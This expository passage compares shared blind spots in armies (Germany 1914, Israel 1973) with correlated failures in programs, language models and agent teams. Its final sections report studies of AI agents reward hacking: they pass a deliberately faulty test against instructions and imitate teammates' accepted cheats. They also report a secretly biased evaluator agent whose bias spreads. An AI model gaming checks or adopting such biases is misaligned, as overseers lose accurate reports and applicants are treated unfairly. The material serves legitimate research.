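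This argument only works if the witnesses were independent. If their training led them all to take any hidden rifleman for a civilian, thousands of honest soldiers would report the same guerrillas, and the number of reports would add very little evidence that the guerrillas existed. Brüll and Warland add that Keller used only about forty of the files. No reviewer accepted his claim that the Belgian government was behind the shooting. Organising it would have left traces, and Belgian mayors had orders to collect civilians' weapons. Fifty-four Belgian and German historians, including Brüll and Warland, signed a public protest against the book.

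Gerd Krumeich, a well-known German historian of the war, wrote the foreword to *Schuldfragen* and defends part of its case. In *Gerd Krumeich*, an interview with Pöhlmann (2018), he complains that Horne and Kramer wrote that German witnesses "claimed" things but took Allied witnesses at their word. He thinks Keller has too little evidence that Belgian attacks were organised from the top, but suspects that Belgians planned them locally, because he cannot otherwise explain the huge number of incidents. A delusion shared across the German army would explain the number equally well.

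The older consensus also had a political motive. Pöhlmann (2017) notes that research from the late 1950s served the reconciliation of Belgium and West Germany. But at least one of the German researchers, Franz Petri, had already concluded in 1931, on a study trip to the Belgian town of Andenne, that the German version had no foundation. According to Brüll and Warland, he kept this quiet for fear of damaging his career.

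Historians also disagree about where the belief came from. Markus Pöhlmann rejects the link to 1870–71 and points to the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. *A predisposition to brutality?* (2019) argues that German reprisals in 1870–71 were ordinary for the century. At Bazeilles, for example, Bavarian troops seized about a hundred people they suspected of illegal fighting and released them unharmed the next day. This weakens the idea that the German army inherited a habit of brutality from that war. It is less of a problem for the idea that officers inherited a story about the war, since officers could have exaggerated the story over forty years.

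### Was German doctrine the cause?

Two armies with other training behaved no better than the German army in similar conditions, which is evidence against German training as the cause of the killings. Russian troops killed 1,491 German civilians in East Prussia in August and September 1914, about nine for every 10,000 people in the invaded area. German troops killed about seven of every 10,000 Belgians. Kramer now thinks the Austro-Hungarian army killed civilians in Serbia on a scale that far exceeded the German shootings. However, Dokumente/Documents reports that the 2001 book found the violence in Belgium and France worse than on most other fronts.

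Fear during an invasion can therefore lead armies with different training to commit such killings. But the Austro-Hungarian troops in Serbia faced real partisans, and many Serbian soldiers had no uniforms. In Belgium there were, at most, scattered incidents of resistance, yet widely separated regiments under different generals reacted as if the whole population had risen. Training explains this better than imitation does. Orders and false reports clearly contributed, but their effect is hard to separate from that of training because the officers who wrote them expected guerrillas.

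### The Israeli army before October 1973

In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days. Gawrych, in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a history for the U.S. Army, credits the victory to excellent intelligence, an air force that destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground, and armoured brigades that crossed the Sinai desert with little or no infantry. Israel then rebuilt its army around that success, converting infantry brigades to armour, leaving the remaining mechanised infantry to mop up, and relying on aircraft to do much of the work of artillery.

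Nearly all of Israel's senior officers also shared the assumption that Egypt would not start a major war until it could challenge the Israeli air force and strike deep inside Israel, which they expected to take another couple of years. Eliyahu Ze'ira, the head of military intelligence, promised 48 hours' warning, and every war plan depended on getting it. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had given up on reconquering the whole Sinai by force. He wanted to cross the Suez Canal, take a strip of land under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and inflict enough losses to force negotiations. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973.

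The Agranat Commission, which investigated the war, blamed the intelligence assumption, and Israelis still use the Hebrew word for it, *konzepzia*, as a term of abuse. Oren, in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, questions that explanation and notes that nobody can plan operations without working assumptions. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) holds the military leadership equally to blame, because it too missed Sadat's change of aim. A wrong estimate from one office is shared information, and it would have surprised Israeli units whatever tactics they had learned. The reliance on tanks, however, was doctrine, and because of it the army lost a good part of a division two days after the war began.

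### 8 October

By dawn on 7 October, about 50,000 Egyptian soldiers had crossed the canal. Their wire-guided Sagger missiles could destroy tanks, and their anti-aircraft missiles kept most Israeli aircraft away. Modern War Institute's *Reconstitution Under Fire* describes the Israeli army of that October as having unquestioned faith in the quality of its troops.

General Avraham Adan's division, with 183 tanks and four artillery guns, was to attack the next morning. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted it to move south, parallel to the canal, and stay at least three kilometres from it to avoid the worst of the anti-tank fire. But shortly after midnight Shmuel Gonen, who commanded the front, told Adan to approach the canal and prepare to cross it. Then the leading brigade drove too far inland, missed the Egyptian flank and had to attack head-on.

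At 11 a.m. Haim Adini's battalion charged with 25 tanks, came within 800 metres of the canal and lost 18 tanks in minutes. At 1.30 p.m. Asaf Yaguri's battalion, from another brigade, charged the same Egyptian division with 25 tanks and also lost 18. Later Dan Sapir, fighting alongside a third brigade, led 15 tanks against a hill called Hamutal and died about a kilometre short of it. By evening Adan had about 100 tanks left.

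These failures look like a textbook case of a shared blind spot, and Adan himself later wrote that "we were prisoners of our own doctrine". He meant the idea that the army had to attack quickly and carry the war onto enemy territory. Having commanded the Armored Corps, he was blaming a doctrine he had helped to run. But several other causes coupled his battalions that day:

- **Orders.** Gonen had set them all the same objective, and he changed it without precise intelligence.
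- **False information.** Israeli intelligence counted 400 Egyptian tanks on the east bank when there were closer to 800. At 10.05 a.m. Gonen's headquarters reported that the Egyptian army was about to collapse.
- **Missing equipment.** The division had almost no artillery or infantry to suppress the missile crews. This was partly a result of the doctrine, and partly of the surprise, which had forced Israel to send its aircraft to the Syrian front.

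Imitation played little part, because the battalions hardly knew what their neighbours were doing. The officer covering Yaguri's charge did not know who Yaguri was.

The next day gives better evidence about doctrine, because one commander acted against his orders. Elazar told his generals to go onto the defensive and avoid battles of attrition, but Ariel Sharon, whose division stood next to Adan's, attacked repeatedly and lost about fifty tanks without gaining ground. However, Sharon had a reputation for ignoring caution, and other officers from the same army had been more careful. Adan had wanted to wait for the reserves before any major attack, and at dusk on the 8th one battalion commander declined to make a full assault on Hamutal.

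The Egyptian army then made a similar mistake. On 14 October Sadat, under pressure to help Syria, sent four armoured brigades and a mechanised one across open ground beyond the cover of his missiles. Egypt lost about 250 tanks in a day, more than in the whole war until then. Its generals had seen the danger and argued against the attack, so here the order was plainly to blame. The defeat also suggests that charging prepared anti-tank defences would have been disastrous for almost any army, whatever its training.

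### Three days to change

Murray (2009) judges in *Military Adaptation in War* that most armies try to impose their prewar ideas on the war they are fighting and adapt only after great losses. But in a chapter on 1973, he credits the Israelis with making significant changes quickly. Elazar suspended attacks in the Sinai just after midnight on 9 October, a few hours after Adan's defeat, and on the 10th he put a former chief of staff, Haim Bar-Lev, in charge of the front. On the 11th the army opened a course for instructors on TOW anti-tank missiles, which had just arrived from the United States. Israeli troops with TOWs were waiting in defensive positions when the Egyptians attacked on the 14th, and Sharon's division crossed the canal the following night.

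The Israelis had time to adapt in 1973 because Sadat ordered a pause after Egypt's first successes, and large-scale Egyptian attacks stopped for several days. The French had no such pause at Sedan in 1940. The Israeli victory of 14 October is also limited evidence of learning, since the Israelis were now defending and the Egyptians were in the open.

### Why a collection of defeats misleads

So far, nearly all the evidence about blind spots comes from disasters. Historians study disasters to learn what went wrong, and they often find a belief that the defeated officers shared, but officers in victorious armies share beliefs too.

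Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 armies each fight one war. Of the 80 that train their units alike, 40% lose, compared with 60% of the other 20. A book about all the defeats would describe 44 armies, and 32 of them, or 73%, would have had a common doctrine. Readers might conclude that common doctrine is dangerous, although it made these armies less likely to lose. To see this, they would need to know that 80% of all the armies had a common doctrine.

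Victory makes the problem worse because winners seldom change a method that worked. In the foreword to Gawrych's study, Colonel Jerry Morelock observes that defeated armies are often readier to reform. An army may therefore win several wars with a common doctrine before an enemy finds the doctrine's weak point, and a historian who starts from the defeat will miss the earlier victories. Knox had the opposite bias, since his examples of common doctrine were mostly victors.

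The table sorts the cases so far by training and result. "Failure" means that units misjudged their situation together or lost the action, so the German shootings count as a failure even though the Germans were winning the campaign.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Common training | Prussia, 1866 and 1870; Japan, 1904–05; Israel, 1967; French First Army at Gembloux, 1940; Israel, 14 October 1973 | German shootings of civilians, 1914; French at Sedan, 1940; Israel, 8 October 1973 |
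| Varied training | French at the Charmes gap, August 1914 (disputed) | Russia, 1904–05; French on the frontiers, August 1914 (disputed) |

The two disputed entries are placed correctly only if Castelnau was right that French doctrine was incoherent. If Sanders is right, both belong in the top row, and the table contains no army that succeeded with varied training. That cell has the fewest entries, perhaps because most modern armies issue common manuals and few historians look for disagreement inside a winning army. The cell for varied training and failure also has few entries, and only the Russian defeat certainly belongs there.

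The eleven entries also amount to fewer than eleven independent cases, because France and Israel supply seven of them. Israel appears three times in six years, and it went from success to failure more because of the new Egyptian methods than because of any change in Israeli training. No entry shows that the training caused the result, either. Prussia, for instance, may have won for reasons unrelated to doctrine.

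### What a fair comparison would need

A researcher would have to choose the cases before knowing how they ended, for example by taking every division in a campaign. The researcher would also have to measure common training with evidence from before the fighting, such as which schools the officers attended or how their units performed on manoeuvres, because after a defeat people are too likely to conclude that everyone had believed the same thing.

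Horne and Kramer listed the places where German units killed civilians, but testing the effect of doctrine also requires a list of the regiments that came under fire from unseen riflemen and killed no civilians. With both lists, a researcher could check whether regiments with the same training reacted alike more often than regiments with different training. Bavaria kept its own staff college until the war, so comparing Bavarian and Prussian regiments might be possible, although the two armies had much in common and often fought on different ground.

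The researcher would then need to count the benefits of common training as well as the errors, including times when a captain correctly guessed what his neighbour would do. Such successes rarely leave a record. No quantitative study appears to have compared armies in this way. The closest evidence is the counts of civilian deaths in Belgium and East Prussia, which allow a comparison of the results of two invasions but don't measure how uniformly either army had trained.

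Peacetime exercises might offer a better test than battles. Umpires could give captains from different schools the same map, orders and reports, keep them from talking to one another, and record what each decided.

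## Experiments on whether programs and AI models make the same mistakes

Computer scientists have run similar exercises with programs and AI models in place of captains. They give every system the same problems and count how often several systems fail on the same one. Nobody commands the systems and they never see each other's answers, so orders and imitation cannot explain the joint failures. The cause must be the problems themselves or how people made the systems. To judge what common training adds, we first need a control case in which different people made the systems separately.

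### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software safer through *N-version programming*. Several programmers working separately write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 airliner already relied on two separately written programs to control its wing slats and flaps. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together about once in a million cases.

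In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently, and they published the results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to check simulated radar data for 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests.

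The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in slightly under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does on a computer that rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that, seen from one of the points, the other two can be in opposite directions as well as in the same direction. Programs from both universities had these shared faults. A participant with over ten years of professional experience wrote a program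 that failed on the same cases as one by a student with none.

### Objections to the experiment

The critics came mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where Algirdas Avizienis had helped invent N-version programming. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis and his former students complained that the programmers were students on a class project with a six-page specification. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had used students too. One UCLA specification was 64 pages long, but it included details of the algorithms, which makes programs more alike.

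The critics also thought that better methods and more testing would have removed the shared faults. Yet the average program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed in only 0.07% of cases. The figure was 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, though the UCLA team may have deliberately picked difficult cases. Leveson and a colleague later found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that make programs fail together. The people who design tests may overlook the same things as the people who write programs.

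Another objection is that Knight and Leveson counted every case on which most versions failed, although a voter accepts a wrong answer only if most versions give the same one. If the versions all fail differently, the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. Which view is right depends on what the system is for. On the A310, a disagreement disconnects the system and the crew can land safely by other means, but an interceptor that does not launch cannot stop its target.

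The best evidence against the critics comes from a NASA team that included one of them. The team tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Redundancy still helped. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes, the average trio failed in 0.004% of cases, about a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the failures had been independent, the trios would have failed in about 0.0001% of cases, or one in a million. The shared errors therefore removed most of the expected benefit, but the remaining benefit was still large.

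### Some inputs are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programmers who never met could make the same mistakes, even without common training. For each input, θ (theta) is the proportion of everyone who might write the program whose version would fail on it. If two of these people are picked at random, their programs fail independently on any one input, so both fail with probability θ².

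The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ² over all inputs. This equals the square of the average θ, which is what independence predicts, plus the variance of θ. So if e is the average failure rate, the correlation between two programs' errors is

ρ = (variance of θ) / (e(1 − e))

The correlation is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If we pick the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

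When errors are rare, small differences in difficulty between inputs matter more. In one of their invented examples, about 99% of inputs cause no programmer to fail, and each of the rest causes at most 10% of programmers to fail. The average program fails twice in 10,000 cases. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five versions would fail less than once in a billion cases. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17 versions to reach that level. On inputs where most programmers would fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as adding scouts does when each is right less than half the time.

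Joint failure therefore does not prove that common training caused it, since some inputs are hard for programmers whatever their training. But training also affects difficulty. If every programmer had learned geometry from a book that left out the second way for three points to lie on a line, θ would be close to 1 for such points, while programmers who had learned from a better book would find them easy. In this model, common training matters because it changes which inputs are hard, and for how many people.

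### AI models that miss the same questions

Most of the AI models in these experiments are *large language models*, which learn from huge collections of text and can answer questions in words. They resemble programs written by separate programmers because different companies build them, but the companies train them on much of the same text.

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models released by early 2025 on multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

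Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but accuracy was more strongly associated with agreement. On Helm, sharing a company was associated with about two percentage points more agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's accuracy was associated with more than five. One explanation is that better models are becoming more alike. Another is that good models make few careless errors, so the questions they still miss mostly have a tempting wrong option. The answer key may also be wrong on some of those questions, in which case the best models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

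Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés for real job advertisements, which is closer to a decision people might give to an AI. In their simulation, each of 20 firms interviews its top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview from any firm. When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20% got none. Part of that difference reflects good judgment, since every firm should turn down an applicant who does not fit the job.

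### Forecasts by three companies' models

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions about real events from the forecasting site Metaculus to three models from about 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability for each question, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of the three pairs of models had correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. At the average correlation of 0.77, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

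The events had all been settled by the time Spiro asked about them, so the outcomes might have been in the models' training data. When he excluded the 27% of questions on which all three models were very confident and right, the correlation hardly changed.

Spiro contrasts these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the human figures come from other research. The measure also produces high correlations for forecasters who know nothing. If two people answer 50% to every question, their errors are always identical because they depend only on what happened. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that nobody could have foreseen, just as some inputs were hard for every programmer. Isolating what the models share would require individual human forecasts on the same questions.

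All three models did share a bias toward predicting that things would happen. Spiro suggests several possible causes, including overlapping training text and similar training methods. The Metaculus community did better than the models, so more accurate forecasts were possible. In five subject areas, the models' errors resembled those that the Metaculus community made before ChatGPT came out. This is consistent with the models having learned their biases from human writing, but five subject areas are too few to show that they did.

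### Knight and Leveson's test with AI programmers

About forty years after Knight and Leveson's experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 69 combinations of five agent tools, 23 models from about 2025 and early 2026, and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

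The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Only the programs written by OpenAI's Codex had no failures. In each language, two or more programs failed on exactly 419 test cases, so this mistake probably accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

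Voting seemed to help a good deal. The average program failed 387 times in a million, and the average trio 131 times. But more than half of the average for single programs comes from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, and the other two members of a trio can easily outvote it. When two members had the circle mistake, the vote repeated it. The median program and the median trio both had no failures.

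Ron and colleagues made only one program with each combination, so their data do not show whether the same agent would make the same mistake again. Unlike a model answering a quiz, their agents had tools for testing their own code, along with 15 worked examples, but many still submitted code that got the circle wrong.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, from Command R (2024) to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 (2026). On 305 multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini, was right 90.5% of the time and the worst 57.7%. A majority vote of all 15 was right only 84.3% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

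Manrique and colleagues are only partly right that voting does not help because the models fail together. The average model scored about 75%, and the vote scored almost ten points higher. It lost to the best model partly because it counted the weakest models equally with the strongest. But shared errors did lower the vote's accuracy considerably, since it would have been right at least 98% of the time if the 15 models had made independent errors.

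On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A method that picks one of the models' answers can never do better than that. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves this limit for the general case. In practice the method will do worse, because it will sometimes pick a wrong answer when another model has the right one.

Some of the failures are only weak evidence about the models' training. All 15 models missed the same five questions, but one asked about a government resolution that the prompt did not include. Another hard question depended on a court ruling from late 2024, which some of the models probably could not have seen. Captains whose orders lacked the same page would also make the same mistake, whatever school they had attended.

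### Which differences between models matter

Getting a second opinion from a different supplier's model can achieve little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge other models' answers. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. The 15 models in the Colombian test also fell into groups by ability, with Claude Opus 4.5 answering more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

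In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to predict which models fail together. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They used a compression program, which shortens text by storing repeated patterns only once, to measure how different the models' writing was. If two models write alike, compressing their answers together saves extra space. To remove the effect of how often each model uses each character, they scrambled the order of the characters in every answer and adjusted for the similarity that remained.

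The researchers then tested the same models on ten unrelated sets of questions, including mathematics and science. To account for tempting wrong options, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair's wrong answers would match on a question, and counted only agreement beyond that level. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. Differences in meaning between the models' answers did not predict shared failure, which was 0.141 among the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 among those furthest apart.

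The link is weak (a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and meaning), but it had the same direction in all ten sets. Before the scrambling step, the raw compression measure was mildly associated with more shared failure, so the finding depends on that step. Even the pairs that wrote least alike failed together more than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team chosen by their measure would perform better.

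### Copies of one model

Copies of a language model have the same parameters, so they are the closest laboratory equivalent of units with identical training. They can still give different answers, because the model usually picks each word partly at random.

Begin and colleagues found that ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The copies traded in a simulated prediction market, where traders bet on answers and the price shows the group's estimate. Each question offered a true statement and a false one, mostly about popular misconceptions. The copies took turns betting over three rounds, starting with $100 each. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The difference is within the margin of error, so the market was not clearly worse, but the nine extra copies did not improve accuracy.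 A market of forty copies was right 69.6% of the time.

The traders could see the price, so they might have influenced one another. To rule this out, Begin and colleagues also ran copies of four small models from 2024 separately. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The correlation between different models was 0.40.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap on a different task, roughly estimating unknown quantities. The table compares these results with Spiro's.

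| | Task | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Choosing the true statement of two | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Estimating quantities, on four sets of questions | 0.73 to 0.91 | 0.37 to 0.60 |
| Spiro | Forecasting events | Not tested | 0.74 to 0.82 |

These correlations measure different kinds of error, so they can safely be compared only within a row. In both rows that allow a comparison, copies of a single model share more error than different models do, but different models also share a lot. Much of the error that copies share is therefore common to language models in general or comes from the difficulty of the questions.

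In the estimation data, each copy's error on a question is the model's average error on that question plus the copy's own deviation from that average. The deviations of two copies were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. So the copies behaved like Eckhardt and Lee's programmers, with a shared level of error on each question and random noise on top. Averaging many copies removes the noise but not the shared error.

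### What preference training does

Companies train a language model in stages. It first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of good answers. In *preference training*, the last stage, people or another model compares pairs of answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Begin and colleagues argue that this stage causes much of the correlation between copies.

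Some laboratories publish the same model before and after preference training, which provides a good way to test the effect of that training. For Tulu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one almost nine times as large. In a pair of models from Princeton it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but that comparison is less useful because the model was right only 54% of the time before preference training, little better than guessing.

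Eckhardt and Lee's θ, the chance that a copy gets a particular question wrong, helps to explain the effect. In an invented example, a model gets one question wrong 60% of the time and another 20% of the time, so the average is 40% and ρ is about 0.17. Preference training makes the model more consistent, and the two figures become 75% and 5%. The average is still 40%, but ρ has tripled to 0.51. Copies can therefore fail together more often without any change in what the model knows, because they disagree less.

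This consistency is not necessarily bad for the user, since the same step raised the larger Tulu model's accuracy from 68% to 78%. A user running one copy is better off, and one running ten copies to check one another also gets better answers but loses much of the value of the check.

The amount of randomness in how a model picks words also affects the correlation among its copies. When Begin and colleagues reduced the randomness, the correlation among copies of Llama was 0.85, compared with 0.54 at a common higher setting. A still higher setting lowered it to 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. The copies disagreed more because they were making more random mistakes.

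These tests covered models with up to 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models make fewer errors, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that their errors may coincide more.

### From test questions to action

Multiple-choice tests let researchers measure shared error directly, because every model gets the same information, works alone, and is graded against an agreed right answer. No study of a battle can do this. But the answer options affect how often models make the same mistake. If a question has two options, any two models that get it wrong must give the same wrong answer. Even with four options, one tempting option can attract most of the errors, while in the field there may be a dozen ways to misread an empty trench.

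Multiple-choice tests can also make models look more reliable than they are. On the Colombian questions, the best models chose the right option about 90% of the time, but when they had to write their own answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. The models ranked nearly the same in both formats, so a multiple-choice test may identify the best model but give a poor estimate of how often it will fail at work. Manrique and colleagues reported shared errors only for the multiple-choice part, so their data don't show whether models also make the same mistakes when they write their own answers.

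Units in the field also seldom face the same situation at the same moment. North and South reached their empty trenches on the same day because the enemy had prepared both. If one company had arrived a week earlier, it could have warned the other. A test gives every model the same question at once, so it shows what would happen if situations coincided, but not how often they will. The results also depend on which situations are tested. Begin and colleagues used questions about popular misconceptions, on which models are especially likely to err alike, and they acknowledge that this may have raised their figures. Knight and Leveson instead drew their cases at random to imitate real use. They estimated that a million unusual radar readings might take about twenty years to occur, but an enemy who knew about the fault with the straight line could trigger it deliberately.

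Most of these tests also ignore the benefits of acting alike. They count two identical wrong answers as two failures, but for Prat's firm with two divisions, identical mistakes are better than different ones. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) comes closer to the problem of Knox's captains. It used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must work out what their teammates know. In 250 games, three copies of a model observing the same teammate all misjudged that player far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

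Common doctrine is supposed to help units judge what their neighbours will do. A fair test of its value would also measure whether copies of a model predict one another better than they predict a different model, and whether they still do so in situations that all of them misread.

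## Teams of AI agents that influence one another

Most of the models in those tests worked alone, but agents on a team read one another's work, and one agent can lead the others into its mistake. Reid and colleagues distinguish two failures, monoculture and conformity. A team of copies is open to monoculture because its members share a model, and to conformity because they influence one another.

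Suppose five copies of a model review a program with a security flaw that each copy overlooks 60% of the time, and a single objection is enough to stop the program's release. If the copies work alone, all five overlook the flaw in about 8% of cases. If they discuss the program and always adopt the view that most of them started with, none of them objects in about 68% of cases. The 60% error rate comes from their common training, and discussion makes the outcome worse because copies that noticed the flaw drop their objections when they are outnumbered.

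Discussion can also help, if one copy points out the flaw and persuades the rest. Whether it helps depends largely on how readily a copy gives up its own answer when it sees a different one. Training affects that too, so if one copy tends to follow the majority, the others probably do as well.

### Panels of copies

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tests how far agents converge when they judge the same piece of work over five rounds. In the basic set-up, all the agents on a team run on the same model and differ only in the role their instructions give them, such as security reviewer. In each round, the worker agents separately score the work and comment on it. An orchestrator, which may be another agent, combines the scores and comments and sends the result to all the workers before the next round. The researchers ran every case ten times.

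They measured homogenization in three ways:

- *Conformity*: the workers' scores vary less than in the round before.
- *Polarization*: the average score moves closer to one end of the scale.
- *Inertia*: the average score changes by less than it did in the round before.

For example, four reviewers might score a program 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, then 3, 4, 4 and 5, then 4, 4, 4 and 5. The scores bunch together, and the average rises from 3.5 to 4 and then only to 4.25, so this panel shows all three.

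| Task | Workers | What they scored | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Four reviewers, while another agent wrote and revised the code | Readiness for use, 1 to 5 | 280 programming tasks designed to invite security flaws |
| Hiring | Four evaluators | Fit for the job, 1 to 5 | 200 invented résumés, each in 40 versions |
| Peer review | Three reviewers, with other agents as the author and the discussion's summariser | Whether to accept, 1 to 10 | 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference |

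The same trends appeared in all nine models tested on the coding task and all seven tested on the others. In most settings, the variance of the scores fell by about half or more. The average score drifted by up to half a point towards an end of the scale, and its last change was less than about a fifth the size of its first.

None of this is harmful in itself, because a panel that pooled good evidence and reached the right answer would also agree more, become more certain and stop changing its mind. To show harm, Ganesh and colleagues had to look at what the panels decided.

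### Fewer flaws, but some got through more often

Overall, teamwork made the code safer, cutting the rate of security flaws by up to half. But among programs that the reviewers approved, with an average score of at least 3, several kinds of flaw became more common from round to round. One lets an attacker use a link to a trusted website to send visitors to a harmful one. Another lets an attacker add false entries to a program's log.

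Code can get better on average while more flawed code reaches the user. Suppose the number of flawed programs falls from 20 in 100 to 10, but the number of flawed programs that the reviewers approve rises from five to eight. Ganesh and colleagues found that the writing agent kept putting the same flaws back in and that the reviewers grew more lenient. A lone agent that rewrote its program five times might also add flaws, so the reviewers' growing leniency is the better evidence of mutual influence.

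In the hiring task, the 40 versions of a résumé differed only in details that hinted at the applicant's ethnicity and sex, such as hobbies and languages. For two rounds, the researchers secretly instructed one evaluator to favour certain groups and to justify its scores in professional terms. The other evaluators' scores took on the bias and kept it after the researchers removed the instructions. The same bias had more effect in early rounds than in late ones. Here the orchestrator simply joined all the comments, so the panel may have kept seeing the biased ones after the instructions were gone.

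The peer review task separates the effects of shared training from those of influence between agents fairly well. Every model favoured the same research areas and marked down the same others, which suggests a common source, such as similar training text. The gap between areas then widened as the agents talked. However, some areas may have had weaker papers in the sample, in which case part of the gap would reflect sound judgment.

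### Two remedies that failed

Ganesh and colleagues first asked whether randomness in the models' answers would break the pattern. The scores and the way the code was written varied across the ten runs of each case, but the same flaws, biases and preferences appeared. The researchers kept the randomness at default settings, so they did not test whether a team would do better with more randomness.

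They then mixed models from different companies, and the harms persisted in all three tasks. But in the coding teams, one model wrote the code and another ran all four reviewers. In peer review, the three reviewers ran on one model, and only the author and the summariser ran on others. The reviewers whose agreement caused the harms were therefore still copies of one model. Hiring was the only task in which every evaluator ran on a different model, and there the planted bias spread as before. The models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia, so the result may not hold for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

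### Seventeen experiments on cheating

Agents can also pick up forbidden behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied *reward hacking*, or passing an automatic check by cheating. He gave agents programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. He told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test.

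Vaid ran 17 experiments and recorded the design and planned analysis of each before he began. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it worked. About four fifths of them ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams whose members could read a shared record of one another's earlier code, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the rise to a statement in the team instructions that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that statement, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without it. The first-round cheating therefore came from a shared instruction rather than from copying teammates.

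Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison exaggerates the effect of imitation, because agents working on problems that are easier to cheat on are more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one. Vaid avoided this bias in another experiment by planting the cheats himself.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
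|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

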